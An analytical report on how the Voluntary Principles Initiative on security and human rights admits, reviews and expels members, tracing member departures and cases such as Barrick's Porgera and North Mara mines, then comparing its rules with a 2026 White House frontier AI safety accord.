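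A case that would meet a threshold goes into the "Potential Termination Process". The Board investigates and decides the case. It may recommend that the Plenary end the company's membership, or send the case back for corrective action if it thinks the company can still put things right.

The choice of track may affect whom the Board hears. For a corrective process, the text mentions information from the accused member and from other members with relevant knowledge. For a termination case, it also mentions "other stakeholders or experts". Only this added wording would cover the dead protesters' relatives or a doctor who treated the wounded. The Board could have spoken to them earlier, during the dialogue, but did not have to.

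The Board now has an explicit duty to investigate, which is the nearest the Initiative has come to the investigative panels of 2006. But the investigators are other members, four of them companies in autumn 2026. The accused company should be forthcoming with documents and witnesses as part of its duty to act in good faith, although the process does not give the Board a right to visit the mine.

The Board must keep the case papers strictly confidential. It may share them only with members involved in the review, and only as far as they need to know. These members must sign confidentiality agreements. The duty of confidentiality never expires, even for someone who leaves the Initiative. The parties must ensure that sharing information does not endanger anyone, and the accused company must make every effort to prevent retaliation against the people whose rights are at stake.

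This secrecy could weaken the case for expulsion. The Board's recommendation to the Plenary includes only a "high-level description" of the reasons. Under the 2007 process, any member could ask to read the papers, and the complainant could present the case in person. Members may now have to vote on an expulsion with less information. An unsure government will probably abstain, and if the 75% rule still applies, three abstentions among ten governments would block a company's expulsion.

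### Where the case could stall

The Compliance Review Process has no fixed deadlines. It could be much faster than the suspension procedure, because the company does not have to be inactive for two years before the Plenary can expel it. If the guards opened fire in June and the Board moved quickly, the Plenary could end the company's membership the following March. But the Board could spend those nine months on the dialogue alone without breaking any rule.

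The case could also stall at other points. The Board might find the allegation insufficiently significant, perhaps because the company has already replaced the security firm. It might choose corrective action and accept a modest plan. If the Board still votes under the 2024 rules, three of the four companies on it could block a recommendation to expel, even if every government and NGO on the Board supported it. They would not have to give reasons to the rest of the membership, who might not know there had been a case.

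An NGO in this position could have asked the Plenary to look at the matter under the dispute process, but it has no such right under the Compliance Review Process. It can ask the Board again, and it can criticise the company in public using its own information, but it can't use the papers of the review.

Under the 2024 rulebook, a company can also resign, and its resignation takes effect as soon as the Board receives written notice. It could therefore resign the day before the Plenary votes on its expulsion. An expelled company must wait twelve months to reapply, but the rulebook sets no waiting period after a resignation, so a company that expects to lose the vote has good reason to resign first. The Board could still reject its new application.

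### Which procedures still apply

The Voluntary Principles Initiative has dropped its six-step dispute process. It announced in its 2025 report that the Compliance Review Process would replace it, and the list of Membership Obligations it approved in December 2025 no longer contains the six steps.

It is less certain whether the suspension procedure still applies. The announcement mentioned only the dispute process, which suggests that the Board meant to leave suspension in place. But the Compliance Review Process covers unpaid fees and missing reports, which the suspension procedure handled best, and its text doesn't mention inactive status. Most likely, both were available in early 2025 and the Board could choose between them. If suspension has disappeared since then, the Board has lost a useful option. For a company that has missed two reports, losing its vote is a more proportionate response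 than expulsion, and a firmer one than another plan.

Under the new process, "the VPI's bylaws" govern the vote on termination. When the Board approved the process, the Initiative had Governance Rules and the Association had articles, but neither document was called bylaws. In April 2025 the Initiative reported that it had begun work on a non-profit entity in Delaware, whose new bylaws would be "based on the current VPI governance rules", the Association's articles and local law. By December 2025, the Initiative's guidance for Engaged Companies cited "the Bylaws" on the payment of fees as if they already applied.

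The drafters started from the Governance Rules, so the requirement of 75% in each pillar is the best guide to the current rule on expulsion. It is still an uncertain guide, because a new American entity might well have adopted a simpler majority or a clause that stops the accused member from voting.

Whether a member that recuses itself counts as present may matter more than it used to. Unlike the Governance Rules, the bylaws of an incorporated body normally bind it in its dealings with members. A company that lost its membership by one vote could then argue in court that the Initiative had counted the votes wrongly.

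### What the victims' families can start

The families of the two dead protesters could not have started the dispute process, because only members could raise a concern. At most, the two sides could have agreed to let outsiders take part in the consultations. The suspension procedure is not much better for the families. They could write to the Secretariat, which can notify the Board but does not have to.

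The Compliance Review Process is more open about who can bring a problem to the Board's attention. It lists a member and the Secretariat only as examples, so a letter from the families or a newspaper article could be enough. But the families have no right to a hearing or a reply, and the case documents stay confidential. They might learn the result only by noticing that the company had been removed from the Initiative's website.

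The families can still complain to the company itself. Since 1 January 2026, all company and NGO members have had to offer a complaints process or grievance mechanism to people whose rights they may have affected. The date applies only to this duty, and the rest of the Compliance Review Process has no separate starting date. The mechanism should follow Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles, whose criteria include accessibility and predictability.

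Governments must tell people about existing ways to complain outside the courts, such as the OECD's National Contact Points, but do not have to create new ones. Members should also publicise their own complaint mechanisms and, if applicable, those of other bodies, such as industry associations.

A complaint to the company may be worth more to the families than its expulsion. The Initiative introduced the duty so that victims would have access to a remedy, and a good mechanism could lead to compensation or medical care for the wounded, which expulsion would not provide. However, the families would be complaining to the company that hired the guards and then claimed that the protesters were armed. The company does not have to send their complaint to the Board, and the mechanism has no power over the company's membership.

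The duty does give a member NGO something specific to check. Establishing what the company knew about the video may take months, but the NGO can find out in a day whether the families had somewhere to complain and whether anyone answered them. If they had nowhere to complain or got no answer, the company has breached a specific requirement, and the NGO can raise the breach with the Board.

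## Which members have been suspended, removed or have left

The Initiative has had rules for expelling members since 2007, but its published reports name no member as suspended or expelled. For the first two of those years, disputes over membership criteria left the Plenary in "crisis, even paralysis", according to Freeman, so it could hardly have expelled anyone. It is less clear why the reports name no one after that.

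The Initiative readily announces new members. In 2009 it welcomed Pact, an NGO, according to CSRwire. PR Newswire's *Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights Focus on Promotion* (2011) reported that Barrick Gold had joined, and a Plenary summary from that September lists Inmet Mining and Partnership Africa Canada as new members. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPI Activities Report 2023/24* lists ten organisations that became engaged or full members at the 2024 Plenary, a record number.

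Neither that report nor the Voluntary Principles Initiative's report for 2025/26 mentions any departures, although several members disappeared from the membership list in roughly the same years. The reports would therefore probably have omitted an expulsion too.

### What the silence can and cannot show

If the Plenary did suspend or expel a member, the minutes should record it, but the Secretariat posts them on the password-protected part of the website. When a member resigns, the Secretariat passes the resignation letter to the Board, and the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rulebook does not require anyone to tell the public. The rulebook requires the Initiative to remove an expelled member from the website, but not to announce the expulsion. People outside the Initiative therefore cannot conclude that it has never suspended or expelled a member.

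Members' problems sometimes reach the Secretariat without becoming public. According to the *2022 Annual Report of the Government of the United States of America*, a group of U.S. agencies that monitors violence against environmental defenders gave the Secretariat "input on cases involving current and prospective members". The report does not identify the members or describe what happened next. The "cases" may have been incidents the agencies had heard about rather than formal proceedings.

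Still, the Initiative has probably never expelled a large oil or mining company. An expulsion would have been hard to keep quiet, because dozens of members would have had to vote on it and the company's shareholders, critics and competitors would all have had reasons to ask why it was no longer on the list. The voting rules also made expulsion unlikely. Under the rules FIDH described in 2021, it required consensus among all members except the complainant and the accused, so any other member could block it.

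If a small NGO were suspended and lost its vote because it stopped sending reports, few outsiders would notice, especially since the Initiative can leave a suspended member on its public list.

The clearest candidates for suspension are the governments that apparently sent no report for 2024. Two of them, Switzerland and the United States, sat on the Board in autumn 2026, which only full members can do, so neither was suspended at the time. This is weak evidence of leniency, because they may have reported late, or the procedure may not have finished, since the Board can allow up to 24 months to correct a failure.

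### Who has left since 2006

Most departures can be found only by comparing old and new lists. Of the 27 members that BSR listed in May 2006, sixteen were still on the Voluntary Principles Initiative's list of 14 July 2026:

- the United Kingdom and the United States
- Anglo American, BHP Billiton, BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Freeport-McMoRan, Newmont, Rio Tinto and Shell
- the Fund for Peace, Human Rights Watch, International Alert and Pax Christi, now called PAX

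The other eleven were missing:

| Member in May 2006 | Later evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BG Group | Still a member in spring 2010 | Shell bought it in 2016 |
| Marathon Oil | Still a member in spring 2010 | ConocoPhillips bought it in 2024 |
| Amerada Hess, later Hess | Still a member in spring 2010 | Chevron bought it in 2025 |
| Norsk Hydro | Still a member in 2020 | None found |
| Statoil, now Equinor | Still a member in 2020 | None found |
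| Occidental | Still a member in May 2007 | None found |
| Netherlands | Still a member in April 2021 | None found |
| Norway | Still a member in April 2021 | None found |
| Amnesty International | Gave notice in May 2013 | Left over weak accountability |
| Oxfam | Oxfam America announced its departure in April 2013 | Left over the lack of independent assurance |
| Human Rights First | Signed the NGOs' joint statement in February 2006 | None found |

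Takeovers probably account for three of the eleven departures, and two NGOs gave their own reasons for leaving. The departures of the other six members, including two of the four governments, have no public explanation. From the lists alone, any of the six could have resigned or been removed by the Initiative.

Even the takeovers may not explain why these companies are no longer members. *Extractive security*, a magazine feature from spring 2010, includes BG, Marathon and Hess among the participating companies. Shell bought BG six years later, and Marathon and Hess remained independent for well over a decade, so any of the three could have left the Initiative before its sale.

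In all three cases, the buyer was a member, so the company's oil and gas fields came under a member's policies. But First Quantum, which bought Inmet Mining in 2013, was not on the 2026 list, so that takeover may have removed Inmet's sites from the Initiative. Partnership Africa Canada, which joined at the same meeting as Inmet, seems to be missing from the list only because it changed its name to IMPACT.

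### The Norwegian departures

Norway had three members in 2006: the government, Statoil and Norsk Hydro. All three have since disappeared from the list.

The Government of Norway's *Report 2020. Norway* (2021) called the Principles a success and said that Norwegian member companies found their commitment an asset to their business. It added that other major Norwegian companies had shown interest in signing up. The government had sent a letter reconfirming its own commitment in August 2019, but the report does not explain why.

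The government acknowledged "the modest level of current engagement" in the Initiative, which was one sign of distance. By late March 2025, neither Norway nor the Netherlands was on the Initiative's list of governments. The introduction to the Principles still names both among the four governments that took part in the original dialogue.

New laws may have played a part. Norway's report mentions a bill, then before parliament, that would impose legal duties on companies' ethical conduct. A company required by law to examine its human rights risks may see less reason to pay for membership in a voluntary body and report to it as well. In 2022 the U.S. government told other members that "remaining in the VPI" would complement such laws, which suggests that some were thinking of leaving.

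But these laws cannot be the whole explanation. France has had a similar law since 2017, yet TotalEnergies stayed and took a seat on the Board. There is also no public evidence that the three Norwegian members left together. Equinor may have stayed longer than the Norwegian government, judging by another page on the Initiative's website.

### Occidental and Human Rights First

Occidental, an American oil company, was on the list of participating companies that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in 2007. It is not on the 2026 list, and a takeover does not explain its absence.

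Occidental does not seem to have rejected the Voluntary Principles themselves. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Occidental CHRB scorecard 2023* (2023), part of a ranking of companies' human rights policies, credited it with a commitment to them. Occidental may still have been a member at the time, or it may have left and kept its policy. If it left, its guards and contractors could be working under the same instructions as before, but other members would have lost the right to question the company about them.

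It is also unclear why Human Rights First, formerly the Lawyers' Committee for Human Rights, left. It signed the same joint statement in 2006 as Amnesty and Oxfam America, and might have left for the same reason as they did, or because it no longer had staff for the work. The reason matters for judging the Initiative, because if Human Rights First left in protest, then three of the seven NGOs that were members in 2006 did so.

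### Newer members that have gone

Some companies that joined after 2006 were also missing from the list of July 2026. One was the Portuguese oil company Galp, which was a full member in November 2021, according to Vandome and Vines. Sherritt International, a Canadian nickel producer, and Tullow Oil, which produces oil in Ghana, were missing too.

Both still appeared in June 2026, along with Equinor, on the Voluntary Principles Initiative's page for companies, *Ensuring positive impact on the ground*. That page was almost certainly out of date. It included Gran Tierra Energy, which joined in May 2024, but not Aris Mining or OMV, which the Initiative admitted between April 2025 and March 2026. The Initiative probably last updated the page after Gran Tierra joined and before it admitted the other two. If so, Equinor and Sherritt may well have been members until at least mid-2024.

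The number of companies on the Voluntary Principles Initiative's main list can stay the same even when the membership changes. An earlier version listed 33 companies, including Tullow but not OMV. The July 2026 version also listed 33, but Tullow had left and OMV had been added.

New members also offset departures over a longer period. Freeman counted 32 companies in January 2021, and there were 33 in July 2026. By then, at least three companies that had been members in 2021 (Equinor, Norsk Hydro and Galp) were no longer members. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's latest activities report says that membership "continues to grow annually", but the accompanying chart for 2020 to 2025 shows yearly totals for each category, which combine arrivals and departures.

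The lists can also be wrong about who belongs. According to the same activities report, the World Gold Council, an industry association, had received Observer status, but the July 2026 list does not include it. The Council may have changed its mind, or the staff may not have updated the page. An organisation's absence from the list is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that it has left.

Under the 2024 rulebook, the Board keeps a register of full members' names and addresses. A public version that included the dates members joined and left would answer most of these questions without revealing anything about a member's conduct.

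### Why the reason for leaving matters

Suppose a refinery buys gold only from members of the Initiative, and it finds that the owner of the gold mine described earlier is no longer on the list. The refinery's response should depend on why the owner is no longer a member.

If another member has bought the mine, the refinery only needs to check that the new owner will apply the Principles there. If the company resigned to save the annual fee, the refinery could ask it to keep the same policies and show how it follows them. But if the company was about to lose its membership over a shooting, the refinery would want to know what the investigation found, and might stop buying.

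All three companies would look the same on the website. The one facing expulsion could also resign first, without giving a reason, and truthfully tell the refinery that it had left voluntarily.

A suspended company might worry the refinery even less, because it could still be on the list, while a company that had resigned honestly would not be.

Resignations also make it hard to judge the expulsion rules by the number of expulsions. Even if the Initiative confirmed that it had never expelled a member, this could mean either that nobody had used the rules or that the rules had worked and members resigned when they realised they would lose the vote. Telling which would require knowing who resigned while a complaint against them was open, but the Initiative keeps its compliance review papers confidential indefinitely.

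### Bodies that announce removals

Other voluntary bodies publish much more. Members of the UN Global Compact promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report regularly on their progress. Under the Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), its website identifies a removed member as delisted. The member also loses its formal relationship with the Compact and may no longer use the Compact's name or logo.

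The website can include the reason too. The UN Global Compact's entry for one American NGO, which joined in April 2016, gives its status as "Delisted" and the reason as "Participant requested withdrawal". A similar entry for Occidental or Equinor would show why its membership ended, which the Initiative's lists do not.

The Compact also delisted 335 companies in one early round because they had failed to report. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which brings together growers, traders, manufacturers, banks and NGOs, expelled 15 members and suspended 62 in one round, also for failing to report.

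The two bodies removed these members for failing to report, regardless of their conduct. A palm oil company that had driven villagers off their land could have stayed a member by submitting its report, while a well-run company that forgot to submit one would have been removed. The numbers are therefore not a count of abusers that the two bodies caught.

Removing members for missing reports is still a sensible place to start, because a missing report is easy to prove. Regular removals also clear out organisations that want to be listed but no longer do any of the work.

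Such a round would be far more painful for the Initiative. By August 2025 it had received 36 reports for 2024. Comparing these with the voting members of July 2026, excluding the seven NGOs that had only recently become full members, leaves about fifteen reports missing. The figure is rough because the membership had changed in the meantime and some reports may have arrived later. Governments would have owed around six of the fifteen.

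The Global Compact has thousands of members, so it could lose 335 without shrinking much. If the Initiative expelled every government that had apparently failed to report, it would lose six of its nine voting governments, including two that sit on its Board. It could instead publish the names of members with overdue reports and let them keep their votes while they catch up.

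## How the Initiative dealt with members accused of abuses

Barrick Gold, a Canadian company that was then the world's largest gold producer, joined the Initiative in October 2010. At the time, it was investigating reports that its guards had raped women at a mine in Papua New Guinea. The Initiative welcomed Barrick in March 2011 in a PR Newswire announcement that did not mention the mine.

### Porgera: admission during an investigation

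Barrick owned 95% of the Porgera mine and had run it since 2006. Human Rights Watch's *Gold's Costly Dividend*, published in February 2011, described six alleged gang rapes by the mine's guards, one in 2008 and five in 2009 and 2010. The mine directly employed its force of nearly 450 guards. Several women said guards had caught them looking for gold on the waste dumps and made them choose between rape and jail. Other people said guards had beaten them in custody.

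Barrick also housed and fed police squads that the government had sent to the area in 2009. Human Rights Watch linked the squads to the destruction of a community called Wuangima and the forced eviction of its residents. When Amnesty International published a report on the evictions, Barrick questioned the research in its first response and did not concede that the police had used force. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, which had both investigated the company's mine, were members of the Initiative when Barrick applied to join.

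The NGOs questioned Barrick about its application. Human Rights Watch joined a day-long meeting between the company and NGO representatives, which covered many of the concerns Human Rights Watch had raised in its report. The meeting was off the record, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked for a delay or for conditions. Under the 2006 rules, a single objection could keep an applicant out. If that rule still applied, neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch used it to block Barrick.

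They had some reason not to, because Barrick investigated the allegations. The company at first said it knew of no sexual violence by its guards, but it changed its approach after Human Rights Watch presented the allegations in May 2010. It asked a former police commissioner, Ila Geno, to look into them, and he recommended a criminal investigation, which the police opened. Barrick's own 15 investigators carried out more than 650 interviews with employees. Together, the company and the police found at least 13 potential crimes, apparently separate from the cases in Human Rights Watch's report.

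In January 2011 Barrick fired six employees. The police arrested three current and former employees and charged two of them with rape. By then Barrick no longer disputed that some of its guards had abused people. Senior officials appeared to have accepted this by November 2010, a month after the company joined the Initiative.

Barrick also promised to put cameras on the guards' vehicles, track the guards' movements and set up a women's liaison office away from the mine. Human Rights Watch printed the company's letter as an annex to its report, so anyone could check whether Barrick had kept its promises. A corrective plan under the current Compliance Review Process would be confidential.

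The Initiative's visible response to Porgera was to admit Barrick. The March 2011 announcement reported that members were drafting new entry criteria, but did not connect this with Barrick. The Initiative later took an interest in Papua New Guinea as a whole. According to its latest activities report, consultants finished a confidential study of the country's mining, energy and palm oil sectors in December 2025 and concluded that conditions favoured setting up a working group there.

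### North Mara: police at a member's mine

On 16 May 2011, less than two months after the welcome, Tanzanian police shot and killed five people at the North Mara gold mine. The mine belonged to African Barrick Gold (later Acacia Mining), a separately listed company in which Barrick held a majority stake. Barrick took direct control in September 2019.

*Principles without justice* (2016), a critical report by RAID, a British organisation that investigates companies, gives both sides' accounts of the shooting. According to the companies, more than 1,500 intruders, many armed with machetes and stones, had stormed a pile of ore and attacked the police. Lawyers for the victims said the police had let people in to collect rock, sometimes for money, and then opened fire. African Barrick Gold had called the police but denied directing them.

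The mine had signed a memorandum with the police in July 2010, three months before Barrick joined the Initiative. RAID obtained a copy and argued that the memorandum had failed to prevent abuses but protected the company by setting out the limits of its influence. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) describes another agreement, from 2014, under which up to 110 officers guard the mine.

Reports of deaths continued throughout Barrick's membership. RAID cites at least 16 people killed by police at or near the North Mara mine between December 2008 and January 2014. RAID's *Police Violence at the North Mara Gold Mine* (2022) reported at least four more killings. Human Rights Watch linked police guarding the mine to at least six deaths between February and June 2024. One was Emmanuel Nyakorenga, who died at a primary school about 500 metres from the mine. A witness said officers had chased people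 into the playground and fired live bullets. The police said Nyakorenga belonged to a group that had attacked them with "traditional weapons".

Barrick replied that it "does not, and cannot, have any de facto control over the police". The company also said that Tanzania's human rights commission had investigated and found no violations related to security at the mine, according to *London Bullion Market Association faces lawsuit by Tanzanian miners’ families*, a Reuters explainer (Devitt, 2026).

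Courts abroad have resolved very little. Relatives and survivors brought the first case in London in 2013 over deaths and injuries between 2010 and 2012. The companies denied the claims, and the case ended in a confidential settlement. *Barrick’s Tanzania gold mine hit by new police abuse accusations* reports that Barrick's subsidiaries also denied liability in a later British case over alleged killings and assaults between 2014 and 2019.

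A third group sued Barrick in Ontario in November 2022. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case on 7 April 2026, according to The Citizen's *Barrick, Amnesty react as court case is dismissed* (2026). The judges ruled that Tanzania was the more appropriate place to try the allegations, and the 29 plaintiffs planned to seek leave to appeal, according to MiningWatch Canada's *Ontario Court of Appeal Rules on Human Rights Case of Tanzanian Plaintiffs*. The judges did not decide whether the allegations were true.

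The fourth case has a different kind of defendant, the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), which accredits gold refineries. The families of two men killed at North Mara in 2019 argue that the LBMA negligently continued to accredit an Indian refinery that bought the mine's gold. Another 30 Tanzanians have joined them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UK Trial Challenges Gold Industry’s ‘Responsible Gold’ Certification* (2026). The LBMA rejects the claim. The court scheduled the trial to open on 7 October 2026, with closing submissions on 19 and 20 November. A week after that, Africa Intelligence's *Barrick Mining Corp parts ways with manager of North Mara mine* (2026) reported a change of management at the mine.

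### Who asked the Initiative to act?

RAID and MiningWatch Canada have campaigned over North Mara for more than a decade, but neither seems to have publicly asked the Initiative to suspend or expel Barrick. In March 2022, RAID instead asked Barrick's board and investors to end the mine's relationship with the police. The same month, RAID's *Complaint concerning further serious human rights abuse* (2022) asked the LBMA to examine new abuses under its Incident Review process.

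This was a sensible choice because only members could use the Initiative's dispute process in 2022, and RAID was not a member. The LBMA also had far more commercial power over the mine's customers, since only bars from its accredited refineries can settle trades in London's wholesale gold market.

Human Rights Watch, as a member, could have complained to the Initiative, and perhaps did so in private. But in its public statement on the 2024 killings, it asked the Tanzanian authorities to investigate, and in its article on the London trial, it called for new laws and better audits. Neither text mentions the Initiative. This suggests that Human Rights Watch expects little from a complaint there, even with detailed evidence.

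The Initiative has not publicly announced any action against Barrick. Its report on activities from April 2025 to March 2026 mentions neither the company nor Tanzania. Barrick was a member long enough for the Board to have acted. In an April 2023 letter, RAID (2023) quoted Barrick's annual report to the Initiative, in which the company said it monitored police conduct at North Mara and had a procedure for investigating incidents involving public security.

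Other members could have compared that report with Barrick's statement to Human Rights Watch fourteen months later that it was "not in any way involved or aware of" police activity in the community. Both statements can be true if Barrick's monitoring stops at the mine's fence. An Implementation Review would be a good place to ask where the monitoring ends, because Nyakorenga died outside the fence after police had reportedly chased him from near the pits.

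### Kamoto: a death just before admission

Glencore, a mining and trading group based in Switzerland, joined the Initiative shortly after a death at its Kamoto copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Eric Mutombo Kasuyi, a 23-year-old father of two, was taking a short cut across the site on 15 February 2014 when a security patrol caught him. He died the same day. By then, according to RAID, Glencore had declared its commitment to the Voluntary Principles.

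According to Glencore, two officers of the state's mine police, working in a team with company employees and contractors from the security firm G4S, caught Mutombo. He said he felt unwell, and the company's security team drove him to the company's hospital, where he died. RAID concluded from the post-mortems and court testimony that someone had beaten him severely. A friend who was with Mutombo reported also being beaten with a rifle butt by a policeman accompanied by G4S contractors.

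A Congolese military tribunal tried the two policemen and acquitted them that August. It ruled that Mutombo had died from a fall on uneven ground while running away. Glencore said its own staff and G4S had followed company policies and not infringed human rights, and that it had no control over the mine police.

Glencore's internal investigation cleared its staff one day after the public prosecutor did. By March 2016, the company had not published the investigation. It had also disputed the first post-mortem and insisted on a second. Other members would have found it hard to reach their own view of the death, though none of this shows that the tribunal was wrong.

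The Initiative did not publicly explain whether or how it had considered the death. RAID argued that the admission procedure was inadequate for assessing an applicant's human rights record. It asked the Initiative to publish the names of applicants, invite comments from affected people and explain each decision. It also said that a company with a problematic record should stay on probation until it could publicly show improvement.

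The Initiative has since introduced an engaged stage for companies. It resembles probation but applies to every new company, whatever its record, and the company makes its case to the Board and other members, not to the public. Meanwhile, the Congolese state, which employed the two policemen, has become a full member with a vote.

### Cabo Delgado: the mission of December 2025

Mozambique's government, whose soldiers and police protect companies, is an Engaged Member. By 2021, human rights organisations had severely criticised abuses in the campaign against insurgents in Cabo Delgado, according to Vandome and Vines. TotalEnergies' gas project is in the same province.

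TotalEnergies was a full member by November 2021. The company, then called Total, was not on the membership list of March 2011 but published a report on the Voluntary Principles for 2017, so it probably joined between those dates. In late 2015 its chairman, Patrick Pouyanné, promised that its use of government security forces would follow international standards on proportionate force. The company had therefore accepted that soldiers' conduct at its sites was partly its concern.

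The Initiative's most visible activity in the province was a mission in December 2025. The Mozambican NGO CDD organised it with DCAF, an Observer that works on the governance of security forces, and the British and Swiss governments supported it. The Initiative said the mission aimed to strengthen engagement with the government and local stakeholders.

The delegates met government representatives in Maputo, as well as extractive companies, international organisations and private security representatives. In Pemba, the provincial capital, they met the governor, the National Human Rights Commission and civil society organisations. The named delegates came from governments, NGOs, Observers and the Secretariat. None represented a company, which may have allowed local groups to speak more freely.

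The published account does not describe any investigation. It does not name any company the delegates met or any abuse they discussed. It also does not mention meetings with army or police commanders, though some may have been among the officials in Maputo. The only result it reports is that the government renewed its commitment to the Principles and to the national plan it was already obliged to produce.

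The delegates may have been blunter in private. A governor is more likely to meet foreign diplomats who want to discuss a plan than ones who bring a list of killings. But someone in Cabo Delgado whose relative had been killed by soldiers could not learn from the account whether anyone had raised such killings.

### Would the allegations justify termination?

None of the five termination thresholds existed before December 2024. If the Board applied them to these cases and the allegations were proven, it would find most of them difficult to classify:

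| Allegation | Membership at the time | Nearest threshold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards raped women at Porgera | Barrick had not yet joined | Non-implementation, because Barrick failed to monitor its guards | The thresholds apply to the conduct of "a Member", and Barrick was already investigating |
| Police killed people at North Mara, 2011 to 2019 | Barrick was a member, but the subsidiary that ran the mine was not | Non-implementation | The Principles ask a company only to use its influence over police |
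| Police killed people at North Mara after September 2019 | Barrick was a member and ran the mine, at least until about 2023 | Non-implementation | The Board must show what Barrick failed to do, not only what the police did |
| Police or guards beat Mutombo to death | Glencore had not yet joined | Non-implementation, if guards took part | A tribunal attributed his death to a fall |
| Mozambican forces abused civilians | The government has been an Engaged Member since May 2024 | Non-implementation by the government | Abuses reported in 2021 came before it joined |

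Non-implementation covers inability as well as unwillingness, which would help a complainant at North Mara. Even if Barrick trained and lobbied the police in good faith for years, a complainant could argue that the company was unable to implement the Principles there if the police kept killing people. Barrick would reply that its role under the Principles is to try to influence the police, and that it did try.

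The threshold for reputational harm also concerns a member's own behaviour, though it looks easier to meet. The examples in the Compliance Review Process are violations of the law and "a serious proven breach of ethical business practices". The Board doesn't have to wait for a court ruling, since it can corroborate an allegation to its own reasonable satisfaction. But it would have little evidence to rely on if a company had settled the case or judges had sent the case to another country.

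The thresholds fit governments better than companies, because a government commands its own forces. If soldiers guarding a gas plant in Cabo Delgado killed civilians, the Board would have to ask whether the company had used its influence, but it could ask the government directly why its soldiers fired and whether it would prosecute them.

The company in that case might be TotalEnergies, which sat on the Board in autumn 2026. The published text of the Compliance Review Process, unlike the old dispute process, does not bar an accused member from taking part in the Board's decisions on its own case. The bylaws may include such a rule, and it would be odd if they did not.

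### Influence or cover?

Defenders of keeping accused companies in the Initiative can point to Barrick's Porgera mine. Barrick spent a day answering NGOs' questions about its application and several months in talks with Human Rights Watch. The company at first attacked its critics but later fired guards. Defenders can also argue that excluding Barrick would not have helped the women on the waste dumps.

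However, most of that change came before Barrick joined, when it still needed the members' approval and knew a damaging report was coming. Porgera is therefore better evidence that a demanding admission process influences companies than that membership does. At North Mara, where Barrick was already a member, a successor to the 2010 police arrangement was still in force in 2024, and reports of deaths continued. Members may have prevented worse harm, but no public evidence shows that they changed how police guard the mine.

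The case for engagement is stronger for governments. Vandome and Vines note that security forces often move personnel at short notice, so a company that trains the unit at its gate may have to start again with a new one, and only the state can train the whole force. Tanzania has not joined the Initiative, so no member commands the police at North Mara. Mozambique's government does take part in the Initiative, so the other members can at least deal directly with the government responsible.

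RAID argues the opposite, that membership and the Principles protect companies. A company endorses the text, hires consultants to assess its risks, signs an agreement with the police and offers victims its own complaints process. After a killing, it can show that it tried to influence the police and add that it does not control them. This may deflect criticism and perhaps even legal liability. Acacia, which had not joined, even claimed to adhere to the Principles on the grounds that its majority shareholder was a member.

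The Initiative now requires companies to have a complaints process, which makes RAID's evidence on such processes especially relevant. The North Mara scheme made victims sign away their right to sue, and the company changed this only after a court case in Britain had exposed the waivers. At Porgera, women who used Barrick's scheme received about a quarter of what others obtained with independent lawyers. Unless the Board looks closely at a scheme's terms, a company could meet the requirement with one that leaves victims worse off than a lawsuit would.

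Voluntary membership may also weaken the case for regulation. In October 2010, the month Barrick joined, Canada's House of Commons defeated a bill that the company had openly opposed. The bill would have let ministries examine the human rights records of Canadian mining companies abroad. There is no evidence that Barrick joined to help defeat it, but a company that already belongs to a body alongside governments and NGOs can more easily argue that it needs no further oversight.

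Exclusion also has a weakness: expulsion from the Initiative is a much weaker threat than suspension by the LBMA. In the London trial, the families argue that a threat by the LBMA to suspend the refinery would have put pressure on the mine's owners to stop the police abuses. That is plausible, because a refinery that loses its accreditation loses access to a major market. A mining company expelled from the Initiative can keep selling gold to the same customers, though it would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps face difficult questions from lenders.

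Both sides rely on things outsiders cannot see. Engagement might work through questions in closed meetings, and membership gives a company cover only if customers and courts give it credit for belonging. RAID's proposal of probation would deal with part of the problem. After the shootings of May 2011, the Board could have kept Barrick as a member on published conditions, such as disclosing the agreement with the police and reporting every death at the mine. Other members could still have questioned the company, but Barrick would have found it harder to use its membership as evidence of good conduct until it met the conditions.

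## What the admission and expulsion rules offer a frontier AI pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

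The accord is much like the Voluntary Principles. A government and companies signed the same short text, which creates no new regulatory requirements and works only if companies care about a promise they made in public. Trump called it "morally binding". But the signatories have no equivalent of the Initiative, so no body admits new companies, hears complaints or removes signatories.

The Initiative has worked on those problems since 2007, but never for an AI developer. Any prediction of how its rules would work in an AI pledge is therefore an inference from their wording and their record with oil and mining companies.

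### What the accord contains

Two older AI pledges are less like the Initiative. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish their own frameworks for handling severe risks. Governments hosted the summit, but only companies made these promises. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it rests on a law, the AI Act, and developers that refuse to sign the Code still have duties under the Act.

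The accord has no such law behind it. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the text fits on a single page. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
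- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

| | The Initiative | The White House accord |
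|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Governments, companies and NGOs | One president and six companies |
| Joining | Board approval, then a period without a vote | No procedure |
| Reporting | Annual report to members, with publication optional | Reports to the company's own board committee |
| Outside check | Not required | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
| Review by other members | Presentation and questions | None, only meetings on standards |
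| Removal | Vote of the Plenary | No procedure |

The entries on joining and removal are based on what is missing from the long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does better than the Initiative on outside checks, because the six AI companies promised on the first day a form of the independent assurance that Oxfam America never got from the Initiative.

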